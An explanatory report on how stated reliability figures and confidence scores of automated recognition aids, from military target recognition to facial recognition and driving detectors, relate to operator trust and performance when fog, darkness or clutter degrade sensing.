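# How stated reliability affects trust in automated recognition when sensing is degraded

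## Recognition aids, degraded sensing and trust: the basic ideas

An automated recognition system searches images or other sensor data for objects and reports what it finds. It is called a recognition aid when a person uses its reports to make the decision. Soldiers use such aids to find vehicles, drone inspectors to spot damage, and baggage screeners to pick out weapons. The aids make more mistakes under degraded sensing, which means any condition, such as fog, darkness, distance or an obstacle, that leaves less usable information in the data. Users often have a figure for how reliable the aid is, which can affect how much they trust it.

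An operator is watching video from a camera on a foggy morning, and the picture is mostly grey. A recognition aid draws a box around a darker patch near a tree line and labels it "vehicle", with "90% reliable" written beside the box. The operator can see the patch but could not identify it without the aid, and must decide how much weight to give the 90%.

That depends on several things the screen doesn't show. The figure might refer to finding objects or to naming them, and it might come from tests in clear air. It might be an average over thousands of past images, or it might be item confidence, a score the aid computed for this one box. Stated reliability is the general term for all such information.

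### What the aid does

Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, describes two steps. The aid first detects places where something may be by comparing incoming data with stored information about backgrounds and targets. It then tries to identify what is there by comparing each place with stored signatures of known objects, which have to cover different angles, configurations and surroundings. Most newer aids instead learn such patterns from labelled example images, but they too work best on things that resemble their examples. In the identification step, an aid may confuse one known type with another or label a non-target, such as a farm truck, as a particular target.

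Classification, which means sorting an object into a broad class, comes between detection and identification. Each step needs more detail than the one before. Engineers have long measured that detail in cycles, the number of light-and-dark line pairs that an imaging system could just resolve across the object. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, trace the idea from a 1958 rule of thumb to later models. In one of these, the 1990 ACQUIRE model, a 50% chance of success requires 0.75 cycles for detection, 1.5 for telling classes of vehicle apart and 6 for identification.

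An equation from the same family of models gives the chance of success at other levels of detail. If N is the number of cycles on the object and N50 the number needed for a 50% chance, then

P = (N/N50)^E / [1 + (N/N50)^E], where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50).

Suppose the vehicle by the tree line shows 6 cycles at one kilometre. Detection is almost certain, and the chance of identification is 50%. At two kilometres the vehicle shows 3 cycles, and the chances are above 99% for detection, 94% for classification and 11% for identification. At four kilometres they are 94% for detection, 50% for classification and 2% for identification. So "90% reliable" could be far too low for one task and far too high for another, even with the same object in the same picture.

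These models describe human observers looking at a sensor's image, and an automated aid will have a different curve. Sjaardema and colleagues consider the 1958 criteria out of date, and they found no model that accurately predicts detection in every kind of bad weather. It is safer to rely on the order of the tasks than on the percentages.

### How bad conditions remove information

A more distant object spans fewer resolvable details, as in the example above. Fog reduces contrast because its droplets scatter and absorb light on the way to the camera and scatter stray daylight into the lens. Some target models treat weather with Beer's law, under which the share of light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance: T = e^(−βR), where R is the distance and β expresses how thick the fog is. If half the light remains after 100 metres, a quarter remains after 200 metres and about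 a thousandth after a kilometre. A modest increase in range can therefore degrade the image far more in fog than in clear air.

In the dark, an ordinary camera receives less light, so random sensor noise makes up a larger part of the picture. This noise varies from pixel to pixel and can hide faint differences between an object and its background. Blur spreads the light from each point over neighbouring pixels. This removes fine detail first, so blur can make an object hard to identify before it makes it hard to detect.

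An obstruction completely hides part of an object, and how much harder this makes recognition depends on which part is hidden. A tank may still be easy to identify with its tracks behind a hedge, but much harder with its turret hidden. In an X-ray of a suitcase, objects on top of a weapon overlap its outline, and an awkward viewing angle can conceal its shape even when nothing overlaps it.

Clutter can leave the object's own image intact but surround it with things of similar size and tone, such as bushes, rocks and sheds. In a cluttered scene, an aid may miss the vehicle, and it may also mark a bush as a vehicle.

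How much a condition degrades sensing depends on the sensor. A thermal camera records heat, so it needs no daylight, and radar supplies its own illumination. Dougherty reports that Air Force users at the time preferred ordinary cameras on clear days and infrared on clear nights, and used radar only when the other sensors could not collect images. The fog therefore harms both the operator and the aid if they work from the same video, but it may harm the aid very little if the aid works from radar while the operator watches video.

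### Hits, false alarms and the two measures of performance

Signal detection theory describes a detector, which can be a machine or a person, by two measures that a single percentage combines. The first is how well it tells targets from everything else, and the second is how much evidence it requires before it reports a target.

For example, the aid might process 200 scenes in clear air, 100 with a vehicle and 100 without. A box on a real vehicle is a hit, and a vehicle without a box is a miss. In a scene with no vehicle, a box is a false alarm and the absence of a box is a correct rejection. If the aid makes 90 hits and 10 false alarms, its hit rate is 0.90 and its false alarm rate is 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives a miss rate of 0.10 and a correct rejection rate of 0.90.

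Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model behind these rates. Every scene yields some amount of evidence for a target. Scenes with a vehicle yield more on average, but the amount varies in both kinds of scene, so a plot of the evidence shows two overlapping bell curves. The detector reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the response criterion. Sensitivity, or d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

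d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d' of 0 means that the detector cannot tell targets from non-targets at all. The second measure locates the threshold:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The value c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when there is a bias towards "no target" and negative when the bias is towards "target". In clear air the aid has d' = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0.

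If fog weakens the evidence from vehicles, but scenes without vehicles give about the same evidence as before and the aid's threshold doesn't change, hits fall to 60 and false alarms stay at 10. Since z(0.60) is 0.25, d' falls to 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and c rises to about 0.51. An engineer could restore the hit rate to 0.90 by lowering the threshold, but at this sensitivity the false alarm rate would rise to 0.40.

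| Condition (made-up figures) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 180 |
| Fog, same threshold | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 150 |
| Fog, lower threshold | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 150 |

The two fog settings have the same sensitivity and the same number of correct answers, but one misses 40 vehicles and the other raises 40 false alarms, so an operator would have good reason to treat their boxes differently. This is why Dougherty calls a detection rate meaningless without its false alarm rate, and vice versa. Varying the threshold traces out every pair of rates that the aid can reach, a curve known as the receiver operating characteristic. Bad weather tends to lower the whole curve, and changing the threshold cannot raise it again. The probability that a particular box holds a vehicle, called its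 predictive value, depends on both rates and on how common vehicles are.

The value of c changes between the first two rows even though the threshold stays the same. Fog moved the vehicle curve towards the other one, which shifted the midpoint between them and left the threshold on the cautious side. A higher c in bad weather is therefore weak evidence that a detector has changed its policy.

Both measures rest on assumptions. For d' to be independent of the threshold, the two curves must be normal and equally wide, which Stanislaw and Todorov note can be tested with graded ratings but not with plain yes-or-no answers. Patchy fog could plausibly violate this assumption, since it would leave some vehicles nearly clear and others nearly invisible, widening only the vehicle curve. In small experiments, a rate can also come out at exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. A common remedy is to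 add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of scenes of each kind.

The operator has a d' and a criterion too, and a box from the aid can affect either. The box may draw the operator's eye to a detail they would have overlooked, which improves sensitivity. Or it may make the patch no clearer and only lower the amount of evidence the operator requires, which shifts the criterion.

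### Trust, belief, self-confidence and reliance

Trusting the aid involves more than believing a statement about its reliability, such as that it is right nine times in ten. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition. The operator's situation is uncertain because they do not know what the patch is, and they are vulnerable because they will be held responsible if the report is wrong.

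Lee and See treat trust as part of a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The behaviour here is reliance, which means following the aid's output or handing the task to it. Any step can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator who trusts the aid may still ignore its output because other work is pressing, or because confirming the output takes more effort than looking again.

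Self-confidence, here the operator's confidence in doing the task unaided, is separate from trust, and the two combine to produce the intention to rely on the aid. Fog worsens the operator's own view, so self-confidence may fall, and reliance may then rise even though trust in the aid has stayed the same or dropped a little. Walker and colleagues point out that researchers can observe reliance directly but not trust. A researcher who watches the operator follow the box therefore still needs a separate measure of trust.

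Lee and See describe a further distinction within reliance, due to Meyer, between acting on a warning and holding back because the system indicates that all is normal. An operator who carefully checks every box the aid draws, but never searches the unmarked parts of the picture, would be well protected against the aid's false alarms but not at all against its misses.

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They attribute much disuse to false alarms, which are often frequent because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate, the share of cases in which a target is present.

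Misuse means relying on an aid when its actual performance does not justify doing so, even if nothing goes wrong. A bad outcome alone does not prove misuse, because an operator who follows an aid that is correct 90% of the time may have met the one case in ten where it is wrong. Over-trust and under-trust are the corresponding errors of attitude. They need not lead to misuse or disuse, because many other factors also affect whether an operator relies on the aid.

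### Two meanings of "calibration"

Trust calibration is the agreement between a person's trust and the aid's capability. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when the aid's capability changes. An operator who trusts an excellent aid only slightly more than a poor one has low resolution. Their other property, temporal specificity, is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment. On a foggy morning, temporal specificity may matter most, because trust that suits the aid's average performance over a year can be too high for the next hour. Walker and colleagues criticise research that aims for the highest possible trust, and argue that it should aim for trust that matches the system's reliability in the current situation.

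Confidence calibration is the agreement between an aid's confidence scores and the share of its results that are correct. In a perfectly calibrated aid, 90% of the results with a score of 90% are correct, and the same holds at every other score: P(correct | score = p) = p. This is a property of the aid alone, so an engineer can check it with labeled images and without users.

Either kind of calibration can be good while the other is bad. If an aid's scores are too high in fog, so that boxes marked 90% are right only 60% of the time, its confidence calibration is poor. But an operator who has learned to reduce the scores by a third in fog may still trust the aid about as much as its accuracy warrants. Another operator may have an aid with accurate scores and disregard them all after one false alarm.

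Good confidence calibration does not imply good sensitivity, either. If half of all scenes contain a vehicle, an aid that gives every scene a score of 50% has perfect confidence calibration. But it cannot distinguish scenes with a vehicle from scenes without one, so an operator with well-calibrated trust would not use it.

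## What a stated reliability figure tells the user

The "90% reliable" beside the operator's box could be any of several measures. Engineers compute most of them from the same four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) but divide by different totals, so the measures can differ widely for the same aid on the same day.

Overall accuracy is the share of all images on which the aid is right, whether or not it marks a target. The hit rate is how often the aid marks a target when one is present, and the false alarm rate is how often it marks one when none is present. These two rates suit an engineer who knows what each test image contains.

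The operator sees the aid's answer and wants to know whether it is right. The positive predictive value is the share of the aid's alarms that are right, or hits / (hits + false alarms). The negative predictive value is the share of unmarked images that hold no target, or correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses).

An engineer can calculate any of these figures for a specific condition, such as fog or a range of two kilometres. Item confidence is a different kind of figure because it applies to a single result.

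### One aid, 1,000 images

Suppose an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% processes 1,000 images taken in clear air, half of which contain a target. It raises an alarm on 450 of the 500 images that contain a target and on 50 of the 500 that don't. Its 450 hits and 450 correct rejections make 900 correct answers out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 90%. Of its 500 alarms, 450 are correct, which is also 90%.

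Now suppose only 5% of the 1,000 images contain a target. The aid marks 45 of the 50 images with a target and 95 of the 950 without one. Its accuracy is still 90%, or (45 + 855)/1,000. But only 45 of its 140 alarms are correct, so its positive predictive value is 32%.

Accuracy stays at 90% only because the aid is right on 90% of both kinds of image, so the mix makes no difference. In general, if b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate,

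accuracy = bH + (1 − b)(1 − F).

If fog lowers the hit rate to 60% and doubles the false alarm rate to 20%, the aid marks 30 of the 50 images with a target and 190 of the 950 without. It correctly leaves the other 760 images without a target unmarked, so its accuracy is (30 + 760)/1,000, or 79%. Of its 220 alarms, 30 are right, about 14%. Accuracy has dropped by 11 percentage points, while the chance that an alarm is right has more than halved. An aid that never marked anything would be 95% accurate on these images, in fog or in clear air.

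| Figure | Question | Clear air, 50% targets | Clear air, 5% targets | Fog, 5% targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | How often is the aid right? | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Hit rate | If there is a target, how often does the aid mark it? | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | If there is no target, how often does the aid mark one? | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | If the aid marks a target, how often is there one? | 90% | 32% | 14% |
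| Negative predictive value | If the aid marks nothing, how often is there no target? | 90% | 99.4% | 97.4% |

The counts follow a general formula, Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F].

The numerator is the share of all images that are hits, and the denominator is the share that the aid marks. The rule is easier to use with odds, because an alarm multiplies the odds of a target by H/F. At a 5% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 19. In clear air H/F is 9, so an alarm raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or 32%. In the fog H/F is 3, so the odds rise only to 3 to 19, a probability of 14%. The ratio H/F measures how much evidence an alarm adds, and it does not depend on how common targets are.

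Live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, can have a low false alarm rate even when most of its alerts are wrong. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) describes a deployment at Oxford Circus in London in February 2020 that scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The false alarm rate was 0.08%, but 87.5% of the alerts were wrong. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, which is guidance for British police, defines the false alert rate as a share of faces scanned and recommends keeping it at 0.1% or less, a standard the Oxford Circus deployment would have met.

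A lower false alarm rate does not guarantee a higher predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong, so about 96% were right. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that cameras at London railway stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced a single alert, which was false. The London false alarm rate per face scanned was about a third of the Australian one. One alert is far too few to estimate a predictive value, but the comparison shows that the false alarm rate cannot be used in its place.

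### Named conditions and single results

A reliability figure for a particular condition is only as useful as the description of that condition. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a hit rate of 89% on video of 401 people walking past police cameras in London on five bright, sunny days. Even within that set, the hit rate ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date.

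University of Cambridge researchers also tested the company's system for Essex Police, using 188 actors who walked past police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the same matching threshold, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. Differences in the cameras, lighting, watchlist and software version could each explain part of the gap between this result and the 89% figure. A user who knew only that figure would have expected far fewer misses in Chelmsford.

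Users cannot tell from an average accuracy figure whether a particular result is right. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that an accuracy of 99% in testing does not help a user to recognise the one case in a hundred where the aid is wrong. The figure also does not show whether the present case resembles the test cases, which is a particular worry in fog. A confidence score for each result is meant to help users judge that result, but these scores can also be wrong when sensing is poor.

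The word "confidence" is ambiguous. Cancro and colleagues compare two studies of trust that tested "confidence" information. One used the word for the aid's past performance, and the other for how closely the present case matched the aid's training data. Many scores are also not probabilities. A facial recognition score measures how alike two images are under a particular method, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that they show the same person. According to Big Brother Watch, a police inspectorate found that some British officers had treated such scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries.

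### Do users do better with one figure than another?

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews earlier experiments that gave users some kind of reliability figure. Their results conflict. Walliser and colleagues had participants supervise four drones with automatic target recognition. Participants who knew the recognition aid's overall rate of correct identifications used it more appropriately and performed better. Wang and colleagues disclosed a predictive value in a combat identification task and also found a benefit.

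Bagheri and Jamieson, by contrast, gave participants what was effectively a hit rate, "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and saw no sign of improvement over an earlier group without this information. Fletcher and colleagues asked people to find targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings showing how likely a target was did not help them tell targets from noise.

Du and colleagues suspected that the results conflict partly because the researchers disclosed different quantities. Users must combine a hit rate with the base rate before they can act on it, which most people find hard, but a predictive value needs no further calculation. This explanation fits most of the studies but not the sonar one, where the rings showed the chance of a target given the return and still did not help. The studies also used very different tasks, so the type of figure may not explain the conflict.

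To compare the figures directly, the team ran an experiment with 61 students at the University of Michigan and excluded one student's data. In each ten-second trial, a student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and also had to report whether a person appeared in any of four drone photographs. An automated detector called out "Danger" if it found someone and was otherwise silent. The student could trust the detector or leave the joystick task and switch displays to check the photographs.

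Each student worked through 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, in varying order. The less reliable detector made 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections. The more reliable one made 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. One group of 20 learned the detector's overall accuracy, another its two predictive values, and the third its hit and correct rejection rates. These figures stayed on the screen throughout. Before starting, every student had to calculate their group's type of figure correctly from an example. The experimenters did not reveal the base rate, which was 30%.

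| Detector and figures shown | Silences left unchecked | Mean score per trial (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable: accuracy 74% | 47% | 10.58 |
| Less reliable: predictive values 54% and 92% | 84% | 10.97 |
| Less reliable: hit rate 87%, correct rejection rate 69% | 38% | 9.93 |
| More reliable: accuracy 90% | 80% | 12.15 |
| More reliable: predictive values 78% and 97% | 91% | 12.22 |
| More reliable: hit rate 93%, correct rejection rate 89% | 60% | 11.38 |

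The type of figure had no significant effect on trust or on compliance, which here means reporting a threat without looking when the detector signalled one. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every five trials, and the group averages were between 53 and 59 for the less reliable detector and between 70 and 77 for the more reliable one.

The type of reliability figure affected what students did when the detector was silent. Students shown predictive values left the most silences unchecked, which the paper calls "reliance", using the term more narrowly than usual. They therefore lost less time on the joystick task. The groups detected threats about equally well, so the differences in total score came from the joystick task. Students shown hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower overall than both other groups, but predictive values had no clear advantage over plain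 accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against showing only hit and correct rejection rates than it is for preferring predictive values.

Du and colleagues also judged how appropriate the students' behaviour was, treating a 92% negative predictive value as a reason to leave 92% of silences unchecked. This standard is doubtful. A student cannot know which 8% of silences are misses, so they should check either all silences or none, depending on whether checking is worth the effort on average. Many students came close to this all-or-nothing behaviour. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) reanalysed the data and found that 14 of the 20 students given predictive values ended up leaving nearly all of the less reliable detector's silences unchecked, while 11 of the 20 checked nearly all of its alarms. Students in the other two groups distinguished much less between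 alarms and silences.

Every group in the original experiment received a reliability figure, so it could not compare users with and without one. Schuler made that comparison with 78 students, using the same task and a detector that was right in 70 of 100 trials. The detector's predictive values were 67% and 75%. Some students received these values as percentages, some as frequencies and some not at all. Students who received them seemed to settle sooner into a pattern of using the detector, but total scores did not differ significantly.

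Two features of this follow-up may explain the result. Students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so those without figures could work out the detector's reliability themselves, which an operator in the field can seldom do. The predictive values, 67% and 75%, were also little help in deciding whether to check. In both experiments, students could usually resolve a doubt by looking at the photographs. An operator whose own view is foggy has less to gain from looking, so these figures could affect their behaviour quite differently.

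### Should an aid always show predictive values?

Predictive values are the figures closest to what the operator wants to know. The main difficulty with showing them is that they depend on the base rate. The experimenter sets this rate in a laboratory, but in the field it is often unknown and can change from one valley to the next.

The alarms of the clear-air aid in the example above are right 8% of the time if 1% of images hold a target, and 50% of the time if 10% do. A manufacturer that tested the aid on images half of which held targets could truthfully report that 90% of its alarms were right, but only 32% would be right for a user who finds targets in 5% of images. Applying the manufacturer's figure to the user's images may be a harder mistake to notice than misreading a hit rate, because a predictive value looks ready to use.

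The negative predictive value is much more stable when targets are rare, falling only from 99.9% to 98.8% as the base rate rises from 1% to 10%. But almost any aid has a high negative predictive value when targets are rare, because most images are empty. At a 5% base rate, an image has a 95% chance of being empty before the aid processes it. Fog lowers the negative predictive value in the example by only two percentage points, from 99.4% to 97.4%, while the share of targets that the aid misses rises from 10% to 40%. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be even more useful at low base rates, since the aid will be silent most of the time and users will know that they don't need to intervene. If a missed vehicle could lead to deaths, however, the operator needs to see the hit rate as well.

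An organisation that checks every alarm can find the positive predictive value without knowing the base rate, by counting how many alarms were right. But the result describes past conditions, which can change quickly. The share of false alerts in London's police deployments fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South West Londoner, though the 2020 figure is based on only eight alerts. Counting also takes a long time when targets are rare, and a separate count for fog would take even longer. Checking alarms doesn't reveal missed targets, either. The College of Policing notes that police can measure the hit rate only by putting people on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

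A more defensible rule is to show predictive values with the base rate and conditions they assume, and counts are a good way to do this. For the foggy example, a display could show that about 50 in 1,000 such images contain a vehicle, and that the aid marks 30 of those and 190 images without one. An operator with reason to expect more vehicles could then raise the figure of 50.

People also seem to reason better from counts. Schuler cites an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians worked out predictive values from medical test results. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies, which are counts of this kind. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so the display should also do the arithmetic. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the display should show the chance that a clear-air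 alarm is right as a range from 8% to 50%.

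## How poor sensing changes the reliability figure itself

Engineers can tell an operator how often the aid finds vehicles and raises false alarms in fog only if they know both rates for that fog, and those rates may not have been measured. The "90% reliable" beside a box on the operator's screen is more likely to be an average from test images, a figure the software looked up for the current conditions, or the software's confidence in that one item. Poor sensing can make any of these figures wrong: the average no longer applies, the software misjudges the conditions, or its confidence stays high while accuracy falls.

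### Averages from a test set

An aid's average accuracy depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If the aid is right on 92% of clear images and 52% of foggy ones, and 95% of the test images are clear, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52%, or 90%. The screen will still show 90% in fog, when the aid is right about half the time.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how far performance can drift from such a figure. They tested YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector, without retraining it. The detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and keeps only boxes that meet a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector missed at most 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K, a large driving-image dataset. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

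Including bad weather in the average did not solve the problem. The team also used 889 photographs from DAWN, a collection of traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Its miss rate in fog exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors trained only on clear daytime images. The main measure, mean average precision, summarises how well a detector finds and labels objects across all thresholds. It fell by 50–63% at night, 19–35% in rain and 16–24% in snow, but by no more than 3% in fog. The losses also depended on the object. For YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, the night-time loss was 22% for cars and 78% for buses, although the night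 images contained only 57 buses.

The clear images came from BDD100K and the rest from another collection, ACDC, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of these losses. The small loss in fog does not show that fog is harmless, because the label "fog" does not specify how thick the fog was or how far away the objects were.

### Figures for the present conditions

Software could avoid an out-of-date average by storing a separate reliability figure for each condition and showing the one that applies. The difficulty is matching a stored figure to the actual conditions.

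Tests with artificial fog often grade it from 1 to 5, using the scale from the ImageNet-C test suite. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) converts these grades into metres of visibility. Visibility is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. In the Beer's law formula given earlier, a visibility of V metres corresponds to β = 3.912/V, so fog that lets half the light through after 100 metres has a visibility of about 560 metres. The median visibility was 110 metres at grade 1 and 55 metres at grade 5, with wide variation between images.

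One study tested how well five small image-and-language models identified objects in 1,000 photographs. At all five fog grades on the standard scale, accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its level on clean images. It collapsed only when visibility fell from about 16 metres to 4. A reliability figure measured in the thickest standard fog would not have predicted this collapse.

These distances suit the photographs, which the researchers estimated have a typical depth of about 14 metres. In their fog model, the loss of contrast depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so a vehicle a kilometre away would disappear in much thinner fog. A stored reliability figure for fog should specify both the visibility and the distance to the object.

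The software must also recognise the condition. Taylor and colleagues found that weather estimators using only the camera could not isolate fog. These estimators rely on the same degraded images as the detector, so both can fail at once.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes failures of this kind in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary of its investigation into Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system. Tesla had added software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise conditions such as glare or airborne dust and mist, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that an updated version might have affected three of the nine. Because the investigation started from crashes, it cannot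 show how often the software judged visibility correctly.

### Item confidence and its calibration error

Item confidence should avoid both problems, because the aid computes it afresh from each image. A score of 0.9 ought to fall when fog blurs the object. The usual test of whether it falls far enough is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts detections into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that are correct, and averages the gaps:

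ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − score_k|

Here n_k is the number of detections in bin k, and N is the total number, so fuller bins count for more.

Suppose an aid gives 100 detections in clear air a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE), here the gap between accuracy and score, is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. In fog the aid gives another 100 detections the same score, but only 65 are right, so the ECE rises to |0.65 − 0.90| = 0.25. An operator who believes the scores expects 10 wrong detections in fog but gets 35.

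A pooled ECE can hide this error. If a test includes 900 such detections from clear air and 100 from fog, 810 of the clear-air detections and 65 of the fog detections are right, 875 in total, and the ECE is only 0.025. The ECE would be the same if the 900 clear-air detections were replaced by boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong, as their scores imply. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows that calibration error can change greatly with the score threshold, and recommends measuring it only on the boxes that the detector would output in use.

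Mahin and colleagues reported ECE separately for each condition. Two of their detectors behaved very differently:

| Condition | YOLO11m: people found | YOLO11m: ECE | Faster R-CNN: people found | Faster R-CNN: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 55% | 0.021 | 59% | 0.202 |
| Fog | 45% | 0.019 | 53% | 0.244 |
| Rain | 42% | 0.016 | 48% | 0.284 |
| Snow | 47% | 0.016 | 56% | 0.237 |
| Night | 36% | 0.014 | 39% | 0.256 |

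Faster R-CNN, an older design, was poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in every other condition. YOLO11m kept a very low ECE even at night, when it found far fewer people. A third detector, DETR, had the highest ECE, 0.44 on clear days and 0.58 at night. But it was also by far the least accurate in clear weather, so its high ECE may be due to poor training in this study rather than its design.

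A low score does not always mean poor visibility, either. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a robot that searched for hazards using the YOLOE detector. In the paper's examples, even clearly visible, well-lit objects scored below 0.6, and the team set the threshold at 0.12. The robot found 80% of the hazards in two outdoor scenarios but only 50% in a building scenario. *SAFARI* attributes the lower rate to low contrast with the background.

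*Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) found that clutter made little difference to calibration in drone images. The study grouped infrared images by how strongly people stood out from their surroundings. Calibration error was 0.069 in the most cluttered group and 0.065 in each of the others.

The definition of a correct detection mattered more. Tests usually divide the area shared by the aid's box and the true box by the total area they cover, and require a result above 0.5. If a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 vertically, the result is 0.30 and the box counts as wrong, though it would probably direct an operator to the right place. Of the detections that failed this test and had no other person nearby to match, 83.8% passed a more lenient test based on distance. So for small targets, a score that accurately gives the chance that the box is well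 placed can understate the chance that someone is there.

### Misses have no score

An object that the aid fails to detect has no box or score, so nothing on the screen warns the operator. ECE also leaves out such objects. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, the share of people that YOLO11m found fell from 55% on clear days to 36% at night. An operator who checked every "person" box would have noticed almost no change, because 75% of the boxes were right on clear days and 74% at night.

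In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, which Taylor and colleagues review, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another with mixed weather. Only 13% of the boxes the detector drew were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects.

Lowering the threshold can recover some misses, because the detector may have found the object but scored it too low. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) analyses 15,215 misses by a drone detector that used an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. In 68% of the misses, the detector had found the drone but scored it below the threshold, and in 22% it had placed the box around the drone badly. In another 9%, a clean-up step that removes overlapping boxes had deleted the drone's box. This step can also delete the box of an object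 partly hidden behind another. Only 302 drones (2%) had no overlapping box at any score the researchers kept.

Those 302 were about 0.25% of all the drones in the test. Taylor and colleagues found that YOLOv8x never detected 11% to 18% of objects, even when they kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. Lowering the threshold further would recover almost none of these objects. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

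A run-time monitor, separate software that estimates whether a detector has failed, can catch some of these misses. *TRIM* (2026) reviews monitors that check for unusual activity inside the detector's network or for disagreement between sensors. Some monitors assess the image as a whole. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) counts an image as wrong if the detector raises a false alarm or misses an object anywhere in it. A warning about the whole image would give the operator a reason to search the unmarked parts but would not show where to look.

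### Recalibration corrects scores, not detection

Engineers can correct scores without retraining the detector by fitting a function that converts each raw score into a more accurate one. They fit it to detections they know to be right or wrong. Temperature scaling uses one adjustable number and Platt scaling uses two, while isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. In the foggy example, the function would turn 0.9 into 0.65, and the ECE would return to 0.

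Suppose the foggy images contained 100 vehicles, and the aid found 65 of them and drew 35 false boxes. Recalibration makes the scores accurate, but the aid still misses 35 vehicles. If the display hides boxes that score below 0.7, recalibration will also hide the 65 correct boxes unless someone lowers the threshold. If the correction stays in place after the fog lifts, boxes that are right 90% of the time will show 65%, and the ECE will again be 0.25.

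Kuzucu and colleagues observed this separation on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with artificial fog. They fitted isotonic regression on clear images only. In fog, it reduced calibration error, measured by how well boxes overlapped objects, from 18.5 to 10.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Detection error, which combines misses, false alarms and poor placement, went from 69.4 to 69.5, compared with 57.2 in clear images. Before correction, calibration error was slightly lower in fog than in clear images, 18.5 against 20.3, so the fog harmed detection without making calibration worse.

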